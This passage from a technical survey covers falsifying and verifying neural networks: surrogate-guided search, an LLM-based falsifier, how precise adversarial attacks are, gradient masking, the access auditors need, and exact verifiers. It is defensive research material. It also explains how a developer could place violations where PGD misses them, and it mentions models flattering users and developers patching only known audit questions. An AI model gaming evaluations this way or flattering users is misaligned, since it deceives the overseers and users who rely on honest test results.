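$$\text{EI}(x) = (m^* - \mu)\,\Phi(z) + \sigma\,\varphi(z), \qquad z = \frac{m^* - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and $\varphi$ its density. The first term rewards a low prediction and the second rewards uncertainty.

This formula is meant for minimisation, so it rewards any reduction in the margin, whereas a falsifier needs a negative margin. Suppose the best margin so far is 0.4. Candidate A has a predicted margin of 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and candidate B has a predicted margin of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.6. Expected improvement is slightly higher for A (0.100) than for B (0.091), but the chance of a violation is about one in a billion for A and 9% for B. A tester with only a few queries left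 should therefore rank candidates by the probability of a negative margin, $\Phi(-\mu/\sigma)$, and choose B.

The method becomes less effective as the number of inputs grows, because each query improves the surrogate's predictions over a smaller share of the region. The average squared distance between two random points in a unit cube with $d$ inputs is $d/6$. With $\ell = 0.5$, the correlation between margins at that distance is 0.51 for two inputs, 0.04 for ten and about $3 \times 10^{-15}$ for a hundred. With a hundred inputs, the surrogate predicts much the same mean and uncertainty almost everywhere, so expected improvement does not show where to query next. Finding the point with the highest expected improvement is also a search in $d$ dimensions, although it uses no queries. A larger $\ell$ helps if the margin varies slowly.

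The computation for a plain Gaussian process also grows with the cube of the number of queries, so the method suits searches of at most a few thousand queries. To use one on the ambulance photograph, a tester would have to search over a few dozen coarse changes instead of individual colour values.

Control systems often fit these limits because they have only a few inputs and their simulations are slow. In the ARCH-COMP contest, ConBO-LS also uses the dependencies between a model's requirements. *Formal Verification of Safety Critical Autonomous Systems via Bayesian Optimization* uses the approach to put a lower bound on the probability that a black-box controller meets its specification. But a surrogate's confidence is only as reliable as its smoothness assumption. After 20 evenly spaced queries of the one-input network, all outside the dip, a Gaussian process with $\ell = 0.5$ would assign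 a probability near zero to the existence of a dip.

### Learned models of dynamical systems

A simulation returns a whole recording, and a surrogate can learn from every moment of it, whereas a Gaussian process treats the simulation as a single number. A 50-second run sampled ten times a second contains 500 examples of how the system's state changes from one moment to the next.

FReaK, a falsifier from 2024, uses these examples to fit a Koopman model, which makes a non-linear system behave like a linear one by adding extra variables. Take a system with two state variables:

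$$x_{t+1} = 0.9\,x_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = 0.5\,y_t + x_t^2.$$

The $x_t^2$ term makes the second equation non-linear. We can replace it with a third variable, $z_t = x_t^2$, which follows the rule $z_{t+1} = 0.81\,z_t$. The second equation then becomes $y_{t+1} = 0.5\,y_t + z_t$, and all three equations are linear. Most real systems have no exact finite linear form like this, so FReaK fits an approximate one to the data.

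FReaK starts with one random simulation and fits the linear model. It then computes the set of states the model can reach under all allowed inputs. A mixed-integer linear program, an exact method for linear problems with some either-or choices, finds the input with the lowest margin on the model. FReaK simulates that input on the real system. If the input causes no violation, it uses the new recording to improve the next model.

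This is similar to what a verifier does, except that the exact analysis applies to the surrogate, so an error in the surrogate only leads to some extra simulations.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compiled the 2025 contest results for 21 requirements. FReaK was the best entrant on 20 of them and succeeded in all ten runs on each. On one transmission requirement, it needed 6.2 simulations on average, against 251.3 for random sampling. On the steam condenser, it found a violation after 45.1 simulations on average, while random sampling never found one within 1,500. ARIsTEO, which fits a simpler linear model to the recordings, did best on the remaining requirement.

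Other entrants learn different kinds of model. FlexiFal fits decision trees or neural networks, and FalCAuN builds a finite-state machine and searches it for a path to a violation.

The query counts are low because the systems have few inputs and change by a fixed rule from one moment to the next, so one query supplies hundreds of examples of that rule. A query to an image classifier returns only one list of scores, which provides much less to learn from.

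### Language models that propose inputs

The methods described so far start without information about what the inputs mean. An engineer asked to make a car exceed a speed limit would try full throttle first, because they know what the throttle does. LLM-Falsifier, which Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues introduced in September 2026, gets this kind of knowledge from a language model.

Its prompt gives the model the requirement as a formula, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the name of the output that the requirement limits. It also lists the ten most recent simulations, each with its input, its margin, the output at several points in time, and the critical time, which is the moment that determined the margin. In the near miss on the transmission benchmark, the critical time was 20 seconds, when the speed was 119.6. The model generates one new input, a simulator runs it, and the loop repeats.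 The list starts empty, so the model also generates the first input.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested OpenAI's gpt-5-mini on 21 requirements, with ten runs on each. They capped each run at 100 simulations, compared with 1,500 for the contest tools. For 12 of the requirements, the table shows how many of the ten runs succeeded and the mean number of simulations in the successful runs.

| Requirement | LLM-Falsifier | Best contest tool | Random sampling |
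|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 (car's speed) | 10; 1.0 | 10; 4.8 | 0 |
| AT6b (speed at low engine speed) | 10; 4.7 | 10; 6.2 | 10; 251.3 |
| AT51 (gear changes) | 0 | 10; 8.7 | 1; 923.0 |
| AT54 (gear changes) | 0 | 10; 2.4 | 3; 932.0 |
| CC1 (line of cars) | 10; 1.0 | 10; 3.6 | 10; 10.4 |
| CC4 (line of cars) | 5; 58.6 | 10; 176.7 | 0 |
| CC5 (line of cars) | 10; 17.1 | 10; 31.4 | 10; 28.5 |
| CCx (line of cars) | 10; 9.0 | 10; 110.5 | 7; 338.1 |
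| NN (magnet controller) | 1; 97.0 | 10; 2.0 | 10; 38.6 |
| NNx (magnet controller) | 10; 1.0 | 10; 192.3 | 0 |
| F16 (fighter jet) | 10; 1.0 | 10; 1.0 | 0 |
| SC (steam condenser) | 0 | 10; 45.1 | 0 |

LLM-Falsifier ranked first on 14 of the 21 requirements, including two ties. On six requirements, it found a violation with the first simulation in every run.

For AT1, random sampling found no violation in 15,000 simulations, because the car exceeds the speed limit only if several throttle values are close to their maximum and the brake is nearly off. An open-source language model wrote in its reasoning "Need high throttle and low brake to exceed 120 speed" and proposed such an input. However, this violation is also at a corner of the input region, so a falsifier that began with the four combinations of throttle and brake held fully on or off would find it within four simulations. The comparison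 includes no such baseline, so it probably overstates how much the language model adds on the easiest requirements.

To measure how much the extra information helps, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues removed it from the prompt in stages, using the smaller gpt-5-nano. When the prompt gave only numbered inputs and margins, the model needed 25.2 simulations on average for AT1 and failed in one of ten runs. When it also included the formula and the names of the inputs and output, the model could use facts such as that throttle makes a car faster. It then needed 1.4 simulations on average, about 24 fewer, and never failed.

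Falsifying AT6b requires reaching a high speed at low engine speed, and the way to do this is less obvious. Providing names and the formula raised the number of successful runs from five to nine but lowered the mean number of queries only from 60.2 to 50.7. Adding the recorded outputs lowered the mean to 14.2, and also adding the critical time lowered it to 9.3.

Some quick successes do not depend on prior knowledge. On NNx, the bare prompt also produced a violation on the first simulation in all ten runs, although it contained no names, formula or earlier results. The model's default first guess, perhaps a constant signal, must happen to violate the requirement.

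Extra context can also mislead. On CC5, the bare prompt succeeded in all ten runs with a mean of 12.0 simulations, while the prompt with names and the formula succeeded in five, with a mean of 59.0.

LLM-Falsifier failed most clearly on the magnet controller requirement NN, where it succeeded in one of ten runs while random sampling succeeded in all of them. The lower cap of 100 simulations explains little of this difference, because if random sampling needs 38.6 simulations on average, it has about a 93% chance of succeeding within 100. The language model's choices were therefore worse than random ones, presumably because it kept choosing inputs that seemed sensible but caused no violation. FReaK needed only two simulations, which suggests that data about this system's behaviour were more useful than the names of its signals.

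The search failed on the gear requirements AT51 and AT54 for a different reason. A gear is a whole number, so the margin stays at a fixed level such as 0.5 over large areas and gives no sign of progress. The language model can then use only its general knowledge of cars, which doesn't include the exact conditions under which this car changes gear.

Stronger models did better on the harder requirements. On CCx, gpt-5-mini succeeded in all ten runs, gpt-5-nano in one and the open-source gpt-oss-20b in none. All three are well behind the best models of late 2026, so these results probably understate what the approach can do now. But stronger models may do better partly because they have memorized more. The transmission benchmark has been public since 2015, so it, or known violations of it, could be in their training data. Testing the models on new systems, or on the same systems with misleading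 signal names, would show how much of the advantage comes from reasoning about the system.

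## What precision means, and how black-box search compares with gradients

A query count shows how quickly a search found a violation. It doesn't show how accurate a picture of the network the search gives. Someone who calls a method precise could mean any of four things:

1. The violations it reports are real.
2. It misses few of the violations that exist.
3. The violation it finds is close to the worst one, or to the one nearest the original input.
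4. The robustness figure calculated from its results is accurate.

### Four kinds of precision

Black-box search raises no false alarms, because the tester has run the network on each input it reports and seen it fail. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) point out that methods that compute a lower bound on the distance to the nearest violation, by contrast, never call a vulnerable image robust but may fail to recognize a robust one.

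Black-box search does worse on the other three counts. Suppose the lowest margin it finds for the ambulance photograph is −0.3 and the true minimum is −0.5, an optimality gap of 0.2. This gap doesn't matter to a tester who only wants to refute the specification, because a margin of −0.3 already refutes it. But if the search had stopped at +0.1 with the same gap, it would have missed a violation with a margin of −0.1.

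Missed violations then distort the robustness figure. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after an attack, so

$$\text{measured robust accuracy} = \text{true robust accuracy} + \text{share of images with missed violations}.$$

Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and 400 of those 900 have a violation within the permitted change. Its true robust accuracy is 50%, but a search that finds violations for only 300 of the 400 gives an estimate of 60%. More test images would reduce the random error, which is about 1.6 percentage points here, but not the 10-point error from missed violations. Missed violations always raise the estimate, so a weaker search makes the network look safer.

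### Violations that a gradient attack misses

To count the missed violations, a researcher needs the right answers, which only an exact solver can supply. These comparisons therefore cover small networks.

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) compares an exact solver with projected gradient descent (PGD) on classifiers of handwritten digits from MNIST. PGD is a standard attack that repeatedly steps along the gradient and moves back into the permitted region whenever a step leaves it. The table shows four networks of the same design, each trained to resist changes up to the limit in its row. The solver reached a definite answer on every test image for all four networks.

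| Largest change per pixel (scale 0 to 1) | Errors with no attack | Errors under PGD | True errors under attack | Share of added errors PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

The last column leaves out images that the network already misclassifies, since these need no search. At the largest limit, PGD gives an estimated robust accuracy of 60.8%, while the true figure is 51.0%.

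PGD finds a violation only if the gradient leads to one from its random starting point. Tjeng and colleagues found that its success rate fell sharply when the nearest violation was almost as far away as the limit allowed, presumably because violations then fill little of the region. Restarts improve the odds slowly. If 5% of starting points lead to a violation, 20 restarts still fail to find one 36% of the time.

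This also suggests how a developer could make a network look robust when it isn't. They could train it so that as many of its nearest violations as possible lie just inside the limit, where PGD is least likely to find them.

### How far attacks stop from the nearest violation

Some attacks look for the smallest change to an input that produces a wrong label. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) compared one of these, the gradient-based Carlini-Wagner attack, with an exact solver on a network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons. They tried to make the network mislabel each of ten digits as each of the nine others, which gave 90 cases.

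The solver finished 38 of the 90. In those, the attack's changes were on average about 12% larger than necessary, but in many cases the smallest possible change was 30% or 40% below the attack's. The attack had settled in a local minimum. Taking random steps before restarting the descent didn't help much. A small step towards the solver's answer was enough to lead the descent there, but a tester can only take that step after solving the problem some other way.

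Carlini and colleagues repeated the test on an adversarially trained version of the network. On the 35 cases that the solver finished for both versions, the average smallest change rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The attack's averages rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3. So the attack's results gave nearly the right ratio between the two networks, even though they overstated the robustness of both. This works only when the attack overstates both by about the same proportion, which a tester can't check without the solver.

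Marro and Lombardi made a much larger comparison, with about 4,500 images and 18 networks of roughly 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. They ran seven attacks on each image and kept the nearest violation that any of them found. The table shows how much further away each method's result was, on average, than the true nearest violation.

| Method | Information used | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
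| Best of all seven | Gradients and outputs | 4% | 2% |
| DeepFool | Gradients | 22% | 6% |
| PGD | Gradients | 11% | 19% |
| Fast gradient sign method | Gradients | 44% | 32% |
| Uniform random noise | Outputs only | 414% | 1,207% |

Random noise had to be about 5 times as large as necessary on the digits and 13 times on the photographs, because most of its effects on the margin cancel out. Noise is the crudest search that uses only outputs, and the study included no better one, so its figures are weak evidence about Square Attack.

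Gradient access did not guarantee a good result either. One gradient attack, Brendel & Bethge, overshot by an average of 509% on the photographs with settings chosen for strength, and by 51% with faster settings. Using several different attacks helped more than giving each a larger budget. The best single attack on the photographs overshot by 6%, and the best set of three by 2.5%. Running all seven attacks with faster settings took about eight hours on a desktop computer and did almost as well as the strong version. The full experiment, including the solver, took about 45,000 core-hours.

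The overshoot was also predictable. Marro and Lombardi fitted a straight line that converts an attack's distance into a cautious estimate of the true one, meant to be too high for only 1% of images. On images not used in the fit, the estimate was too high for 0.9% to 1.3% of them in 35 of 36 settings, and for 4.1% in the other. The line could be used to correct a robustness figure, but fitting it requires exact distances for the same network, which nobody has for a large one. The study also left out the 12% of digits and 16% of photographs for which the solver failed to find the exact distance, and attacks may do worse on these.

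### Square Attack and gradient attacks on the same networks

For larger networks, the best available reference is the combined result of several strong attacks. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, now a standard test. It consists of three gradient attacks and Square Attack, the random search over coloured squares, which is limited to 5,000 queries. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds.

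Croce and Hein ran it on 49 networks from published defences. On all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points on 13 networks and more than 30 on eight. One network with a published robust accuracy of 66.9% had at most 26.9%. The table gives their results for each attack alone on five of the networks. The numbers are the accuracy left after the attack, so lower numbers mean the attack found more violations.

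| Test images and year of defence | No attack | Best gradient attack | Square Attack | All four | Known violations found by Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2018 | 87.1% | 44.3% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10, 2019 | 89.7% | 59.5% | 66.6% | 59.5% | 76% |
| ImageNet, 2019 | 63.4% | 27.7% | 46.8% | 27.6% | 46% |
| CIFAR-10, 2020 | 79.3% | 32.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 97% |
| MNIST, 2019 | 98.5% | 93.6% | 88.0% | 88.0% | over 99% |

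The first three rows are typical. Croce and Hein's main results cover 46 networks, and the best gradient attack found more violations than Square Attack on 36 of them. On the ImageNet network, a tester using only Square Attack would have overstated robust accuracy by at least 19 points.

Gradient search was also more efficient. The simplest of the three gradient attacks takes 100 steps, equivalent to about 300 queries. It reduced accuracy on the ImageNet network to 31.0%, while Square Attack reduced it to 46.8% with up to 5,000 queries. More queries would narrow the gap, but a tester who pays for each one may not have the budget.

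These results are from 2020, but researchers still use the same four attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes AutoAttack as a popular benchmark and applies it to 1,024 images per network. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that AutoAttack pushed nearly all networks without special training below 10% accuracy, so the study used weaker attacks for its main comparison. Good black-box searches also fool such networks on nearly every image, so gradients mainly save queries there.

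The difference in precision appears on networks trained to resist attack. *RobustBlack* (Djilani and Ghamizi, 2024) tested 13 black-box attacks against eight ImageNet defences, including some of the strongest on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust networks. Even the most advanced attacks had little success against simple adversarially trained networks. Networks hardened against AutoAttack also resisted the black-box attacks better, so part of this failure reflects real robustness. The rest comes from missing violations that a gradient attack could find, as with the ImageNet network in the table.

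### When gradients mislead

Square Attack did better on the other two networks in the table. It also found the most violations on eight of the nine MNIST networks and tied on the ninth. A tester with gradient access has all the information a black-box tester has, so when black-box search does better, the gradient attack must be making poor use of the gradients.

One common cause is gradient masking, in which a network's gradients are zero or point in unhelpful directions although violations exist nearby. It can happen by accident, for example if a developer multiplies all the scores of the ambulance classifier by 1,000. Every image keeps its label, so the violations are unchanged, but the margin on the original photograph grows from 0.8 to 800. Many attacks follow the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which training usually minimises. This loss depends on the scores through probabilities,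 and the probability of "fire engine" relative to "ambulance" is now $e^{-800}$, which a computer rounds to zero. The gradient is then zero for every colour value, so the attack has no direction to follow.

Square Attack only checks whether the margin has fallen, so multiplying all the scores by a positive constant doesn't affect it. Rescaling can affect gradient attacks, so Croce and Hein divided the margin by the difference between the highest and third-highest scores, which cancels the scaling factor.

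They found this kind of masking in a published CIFAR-10 defence. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss was zero for almost every colour value, and an attack that followed it lowered accuracy only from 81.3% to 79.7%. Square Attack lowered it to 48.0%, and a gradient attack with the rescaled margin lowered it to 41.2%. On another defence, the same three attacks left accuracies of 89.5%, 35.8% and 0.0%, respectively. In both cases, Square Attack showed that the cross-entropy attack had failed, but Square Attack alone would still have made the network look safer than it was.

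Rescaling doesn't fix every gradient. On the 2020 CIFAR-10 defence in the table, one gradient attack found no violations, and the best of the three left accuracy at 32.3%, compared with 20.4% for Square Attack. A margin that changes in steps would have this effect, just as rounding scores hides small changes but not large ones.

Testers with gradient access should therefore also run a black-box search. If it finds violations on many images where the gradient attack found none, they should suspect gradient masking and change the gradient attack before they publish a robustness figure.

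### An exact solver against local search

Baheri and Laguna Peralta (2026) found in *Can We Formally Verify Neural PDE Surrogates?* that an exact solver can give worse answers than a local search, even on tiny networks. They studied ten Fourier neural operators, which are networks that replace slow physical simulations and do part of their computation on the wave components of the input. Each network had 85 to 117 parameters. It took as input the concentration of a substance at 8, 16 or 32 points around a ring and predicted the concentrations at a later time, after the substance had drifted, spread out and partly decayed.

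The predictions had to meet two specifications. The mass specification limited any rise in the average concentration to 0.05, because a decaying substance should not increase. The positivity specification required that no predicted concentration be negative if every input concentration was at least 0.1. Both covered all inputs between 0 and 5 that varied smoothly around the ring.

Baheri and Laguna Peralta translated each network into exact equations for Z3, a general-purpose solver, and compared this approach with 5,000 random inputs and with a local search. They call the local search gradient-based falsification, but it was a black-box method because it estimated gradients by finite differences, which use only the network's outputs. It made 10 restarts of 100 steps each. If each estimate took one query per input dimension plus one for the starting point, the search used between 9,000 and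 33,000 queries per network, more than the 5,000 used for random sampling.

Z3 found mass violations on all ten networks, in which the average concentration rose by 0.12 to 0.64. On seven of the networks, Z3's violation was the largest, at 1.1 to 1.6 times the local search's and 1.2 to 2.5 times the best random sample's. Z3 took at most 1.8 seconds, compared with 1 to 4 seconds for the local search.

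Its advantage was clearest on the six networks without ReLUs. These are linear, so a solver can find the worst input directly. On the four networks with a ReLU layer, the local search found rises of 0.58 to 0.66, while Z3's ranged from 0.12 to 0.64. Every violation Z3 returned was real, but evidently not always the worst one. A solver is called "exact" because of how it represents the network, but it closes the optimality gap only if it also finishes the search for the minimum.

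On the positivity specification, Z3 settled all six linear networks, proving that two satisfy it and finding violations in the other four. The longer proof took 2.3 seconds. On the four ReLU networks, Z3 found one violation, a predicted concentration of −0.063, and timed out on the other three. The local search found violations in all four, including the three on which Z3 timed out. Its lowest prediction for each network ranged from −0.088 to −0.577, all further below zero than the one Z3 found.

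Baheri and Laguna Peralta also tried a simplified encoding that replaces part of the network with a constant. It handled networks of up to 3,249 parameters but introduced false alarms. It produced apparent mass violations on four of eight networks, and one of these violations disappeared when they ran the original network on the same input. It proved positivity only for the simplified versions of all eight networks.

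The researchers trained only the last layer of each network, on 500 examples, and they acknowledge that a search with true gradients and more restarts would probably have been stronger. The results don't show how often local search beats solvers in general, but they do show that a search that uses only outputs and takes little compute is worth running before, or alongside, an exact solver, even on a network with about a hundred parameters.

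### How much access an audit needs

Access becomes a policy question when an outside auditor tests the model and the developer decides what the auditor can see. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that query access alone is not enough. They point out that many black-box attacks are slow substitutes for gradient attacks. Some use queries to estimate a gradient that one backward pass would provide, and others run a gradient attack on an open model in the hope that the result carries over to the closed one. Without further assumptions, a finite number of queries also can't show that a model has no failures.

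Casper and colleagues give reasons besides gradients for letting auditors do more than query a model. An auditor who can retrain a model on a few harmful examples can check whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only suppressed it. An auditor who can read its internal activations can look for evidence that a failure is absent. In their example, a model might flatter users by adjusting its answers to their politics. Queries can only supply examples of answers that seem unaffected. If the activations carry no trace of whether the user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence that the model can't adjust to it. Casper and colleagues also warn that developers who know an auditor's test questions can correct the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying flaw.

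The evidence that gradients help is weaker for language models than for image classifiers. Text consists of separate tokens, so an attacker can't move a prompt a small distance along a gradient. Casper and colleagues concede that some black-box attacks are competitive, including evolutionary search, reinforcement learning and prompts written by people. But they argue that gradient attacks find different failures, often strings of apparent nonsense that a person or a black-box search would be very unlikely to try.

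The best counterargument comes from Cen and Alur (2024), who argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors should get at least black-box access, which has advantages of its own. A query tests the system that people actually use. Training data and methods are weaker evidence, because the same ones can produce models that behave very differently. A black-box test also keeps working when the developer changes the model's design, so a regulator can apply one standard test to many systems. Black-box access costs less, needs less technical skill and exposes fewer trade secrets. Cen and Alur compare it to crash-testing a car without inspecting every component.

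They accept that black-box queries can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice, and that auditors often need further information, such as the model's word probabilities. But they think full access to the development process is often unnecessary, because an audit that has to work for many systems can't be tailored to each one.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur's argument about faithful evidence counts against relying on training data or documentation, but not against access to the weights, since an auditor with the weights can also run the model. Their other objections to giving auditors more access are cost, leaks and the loss of a standard test. To address leaks, Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run gradient attacks and other internal tests through an interface on the developer's servers, which never releases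 the weights, or could work on site, as international nuclear inspectors do. They admit that designing an interface both flexible and secure enough is still an open research problem.

Black-box access may be enough for an audit that only has to show that a system can fail, because one replayed violation proves it. Casper and colleagues' argument is stronger when an audit is meant to support a claim of safety. Missed violations make a system look safer, so a developer that restricts access tends to improve its own result. At the least, a published audit should state what access the auditor had and which searches it ran, as Casper and colleagues recommend. Where the developer allows it, an auditor can search with gradients on the developer's servers, then replay each violation on the deployed system, including any filters around the model. A violation that the filters block is still a flaw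 in the model, but it doesn't show that the system as a whole violates its specification.

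## Exact verification and the size of network it can reach

Anyone who has a network's weights can try to prove that its margin is positive throughout the allowed region. The proof requires no queries, but the computation and memory it requires limit how large the network can be.

### From intervals to linear bounds

A verifier starts by computing a range for every neuron. Interval arithmetic takes the least computation, but it ignores how neurons depend on each other. In the example from the first section, $x_1$ and $x_2$ range from −1 to 1, so $y_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $y_2 = x_1 - x_2$ each range from −2 to 2. Interval arithmetic then gives a range of −4 to 4 for $y_1 + y_2$. But the sum can't be 4, because $y_1 = 2$ requires $x_2 = 1$ and $y_2 = 2$ requires $x_2 = -1$.

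Linear bounds keep each neuron as a formula in the inputs. CROWN, a widely used method that Vorobyov and Ilyushin describe, starts at the output and substitutes backwards, layer by layer, until only the inputs remain:

$$y_1 + y_2 = (x_1 + x_2) + (x_1 - x_2) = 2x_1.$$

This lies between −2 and 2, which is the true range.

ReLUs complicate the substitution because they are not linear. Suppose the verifier knows that a ReLU's input $z$ lies between $l$ and $u$. If $l$ is positive, the ReLU is always on and returns $z$. If $u$ is zero or less, it is always off and returns 0. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, call a ReLU unstable if its range leaves both possibilities open. The verifier then encloses it between two straight lines:

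$$\alpha z \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

Any slope $\alpha$ in this range gives a valid lower line, and the α-CROWN method adjusts every neuron's slope by gradient ascent to get the best final bound.

Now let the last layer compute $s = \text{ReLU}(y_1) + \text{ReLU}(y_2)$, and require $s$ to stay below 2.5. The margin is $2.5 - s$. Intervals put each ReLU between 0 and 2, so $s$ could be 4 and the margin −1.5. With $l = -2$ and $u = 2$, the upper line is $y/2 + 1$, which gives

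$$s \;\le\; \frac{y_1 + y_2}{2} + 2 = x_1 + 2 \le 3.$$

The margin is therefore at least −0.5. The true maximum of $s$ is 2, so the requirement holds, but neither bound is tight enough to prove it.

### Splitting neurons into on and off

Branch and bound splits an unstable ReLU into two cases, on and off, and bounds each separately. The ReLU is linear in both cases, so its approximation error disappears.

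| Case | Highest possible $s$ | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| No split | 3 | −0.5 |
| $y_1$ off | 2 | 0.5 |
| $y_1$ on | 3 | −0.5 |
| $y_1$ on, $y_2$ on | 2 | 0.5 |
| $y_1$ on, $y_2$ off | 2 | 0.5 |

The case with $y_1$ off already has a positive bound, so the verifier splits only the case with $y_1$ on. Three cases then cover the whole region, instead of the four possible combinations. The bound for the region is the lowest of their three bounds, 0.5, which proves the requirement.

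The choice of neuron to split strongly affects how many cases the verifier must check. Davis and colleagues try several splits before committing to one. In one version, they count how many other neurons become stable in each half and score the split as $ab/(a+b+1)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the two counts. A split that stabilizes nine neurons in one half and one in the other scores 0.8, while a split that stabilizes five in each scores 2.3. The score favors even splits because an uneven one leaves one half almost as hard as the original problem. Looking two levels ahead near the start of the search let existing verifiers solve up to 57% more instances.

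A verifier can also split the allowed changes instead of the neurons. Deng, He and colleagues (2026) do this in *FOCUSBRANCH* for an attacker who may change any five pixels of an image to any values. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has about $2.4 \times 10^{12}$ sets of five pixels. At 5,000 queries a second, even one query per set would take about 15 years. FocusBranch bounds many sets together and divides a group only if its bound is too low. On small fully connected networks, it verified 87.2% of the candidate instances in an average of 75 seconds, while the best earlier method verified 42.5%.

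### Worst-case time

A network with $n$ unstable ReLUs has up to $2^n$ on/off combinations. Vorobyov and Ilyushin credit the paper on Reluplex, an early verifier, with proving that robustness verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Unless P = NP, every complete verifier therefore needs more than polynomial time on some networks.

The proof translates a standard logic problem, 3-SAT, into a network. The problem is to decide whether a set of true/false variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. A benchmark in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* uses a similar translation. Each network input stands for one variable and may take any value from 0 to 1. One output reaches 1 if the inputs satisfy all the conditions, and another becomes positive if any input is not exactly 0 or 1. Finding a violation then means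 solving the 3-SAT problem, so a verifier that was fast on every network would solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

NP-completeness also reflects a difference between proving that a violation exists and proving that none does. One run of the network confirms a violation, but no known method gives an equally short proof for every network that has none.

Real networks are often much easier to verify than the worst case. The ACAS Xu aircraft networks each have 300 ReLUs, which allows up to $2^{300}$ (about $10^{90}$) combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. Three verifiers in the 2025 competition settled all 186 ACAS Xu instances, either proving the property or finding a violation within the limit of about two minutes per instance.

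### Falsifiers inside verifiers

A verifier can stop as soon as it finds a violation. If the requirement in the example were $s < 1.5$, a query at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$ would return $s = 2$ and a margin of −0.5, and the verifier would not need to calculate bounds. NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, therefore first runs the network on a fixed number of samples and calculates bounds only if none of them violates the requirement.

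A query that finds no violation can also help a verifier compute the minimum margin. With the original limit of 2.5, the same query returns a margin of 0.5, which is an upper bound on the minimum. Branch and bound showed that the minimum cannot be lower, so it is exactly 0.5. In a larger search, the verifier can discard every case whose lower bound is above the lowest margin found so far. König, Bosman and colleagues (2024), in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, note that branch-and-bound verifiers get these upper bounds from falsifiers. If the verifier only has to decide whether the requirement holds, a positive upper bound doesn't let it discard any cases.

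Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026), in *E-Globe*, look for better upper bounds with a nonlinear optimiser that uses the weights. They write each unstable ReLU's input as $p - q$ and its output as $p$, where neither number may be negative and

$$p\,q = 0.$$

One of the two must then be zero, which is exactly how a ReLU behaves. Within a tiny numerical tolerance, every solution corresponds to an actual run of the network, so a negative margin is a real violation.

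On 100 CIFAR-10 images with changes of up to 0.03, E-Globe's upper bound was on average 0.003 from the true minimum, compared with 0.204 for PGD, the standard gradient attack. But PGD took about 0.002 seconds, while E-Globe took up to 30 seconds on most of these problems, enough time for thousands of PGD restarts. The comparison also makes PGD look weaker than it is, because it counts PGD's upper bound only when PGD finds a violation, even though the margin at any allowed input is a valid upper bound.

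E-Globe's advantage over an exact solver is clearer. On problems with more than about 120 unstable neurons, the exact solver typically took around 100 times as long as E-Globe, and many of its runs reached the 2,500-second limit. E-Globe saves time partly by stopping when its upper and lower bounds are close, even if they lie on opposite sides of zero, so Li and colleagues class it as incomplete.

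Their published pseudocode also contains an error, presumably a misprint. It uses the largest lower bound among the cases as the bound for the whole region, when only the smallest is valid. In the two-neuron example, a verifier following this rule would report a proof after the first split, before handling the case where $y_1$ is on.

### What verifiers solved in the 2025 competition

Seven tools competed in VNN-COMP 2025. The regular track had 16 benchmarks, each with votes from at least half of the teams, and nine other benchmarks formed an extended track. The best tool on each benchmark received 100 points, and the others received a proportional share. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics card, won the regular track with 1,566.9 of a possible 1,600 points. NeuralSAT scored 1,430.2 and PyRAT 1,228.4.

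α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 of the 2,699 regular instances, or 95%, and 1,082 of its answers were violations. But 1,080 of the instances came from a single benchmark with two networks of about 4,000 parameters each. The table shows a wider range of sizes, including some networks from the extended track.

| Benchmark | Parameters | What may change | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 flight measurements | 100% of 186 |
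| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | All 3,072 colour values, by up to 1/255 | 62.5% of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | All 3,072 colour values | 64.5% of 200 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | All 9,408 colour values | 87.5% of 200 |
| MetaRoom classifiers | 0.5 to 7.4 million | Camera position or angle, by amounts such as 0.01 mm or 0.00025 degrees | 99% of 100 |
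| Image generators | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 numbers | 100% of 21 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | From one pixel to the whole image | 100% of 18 |

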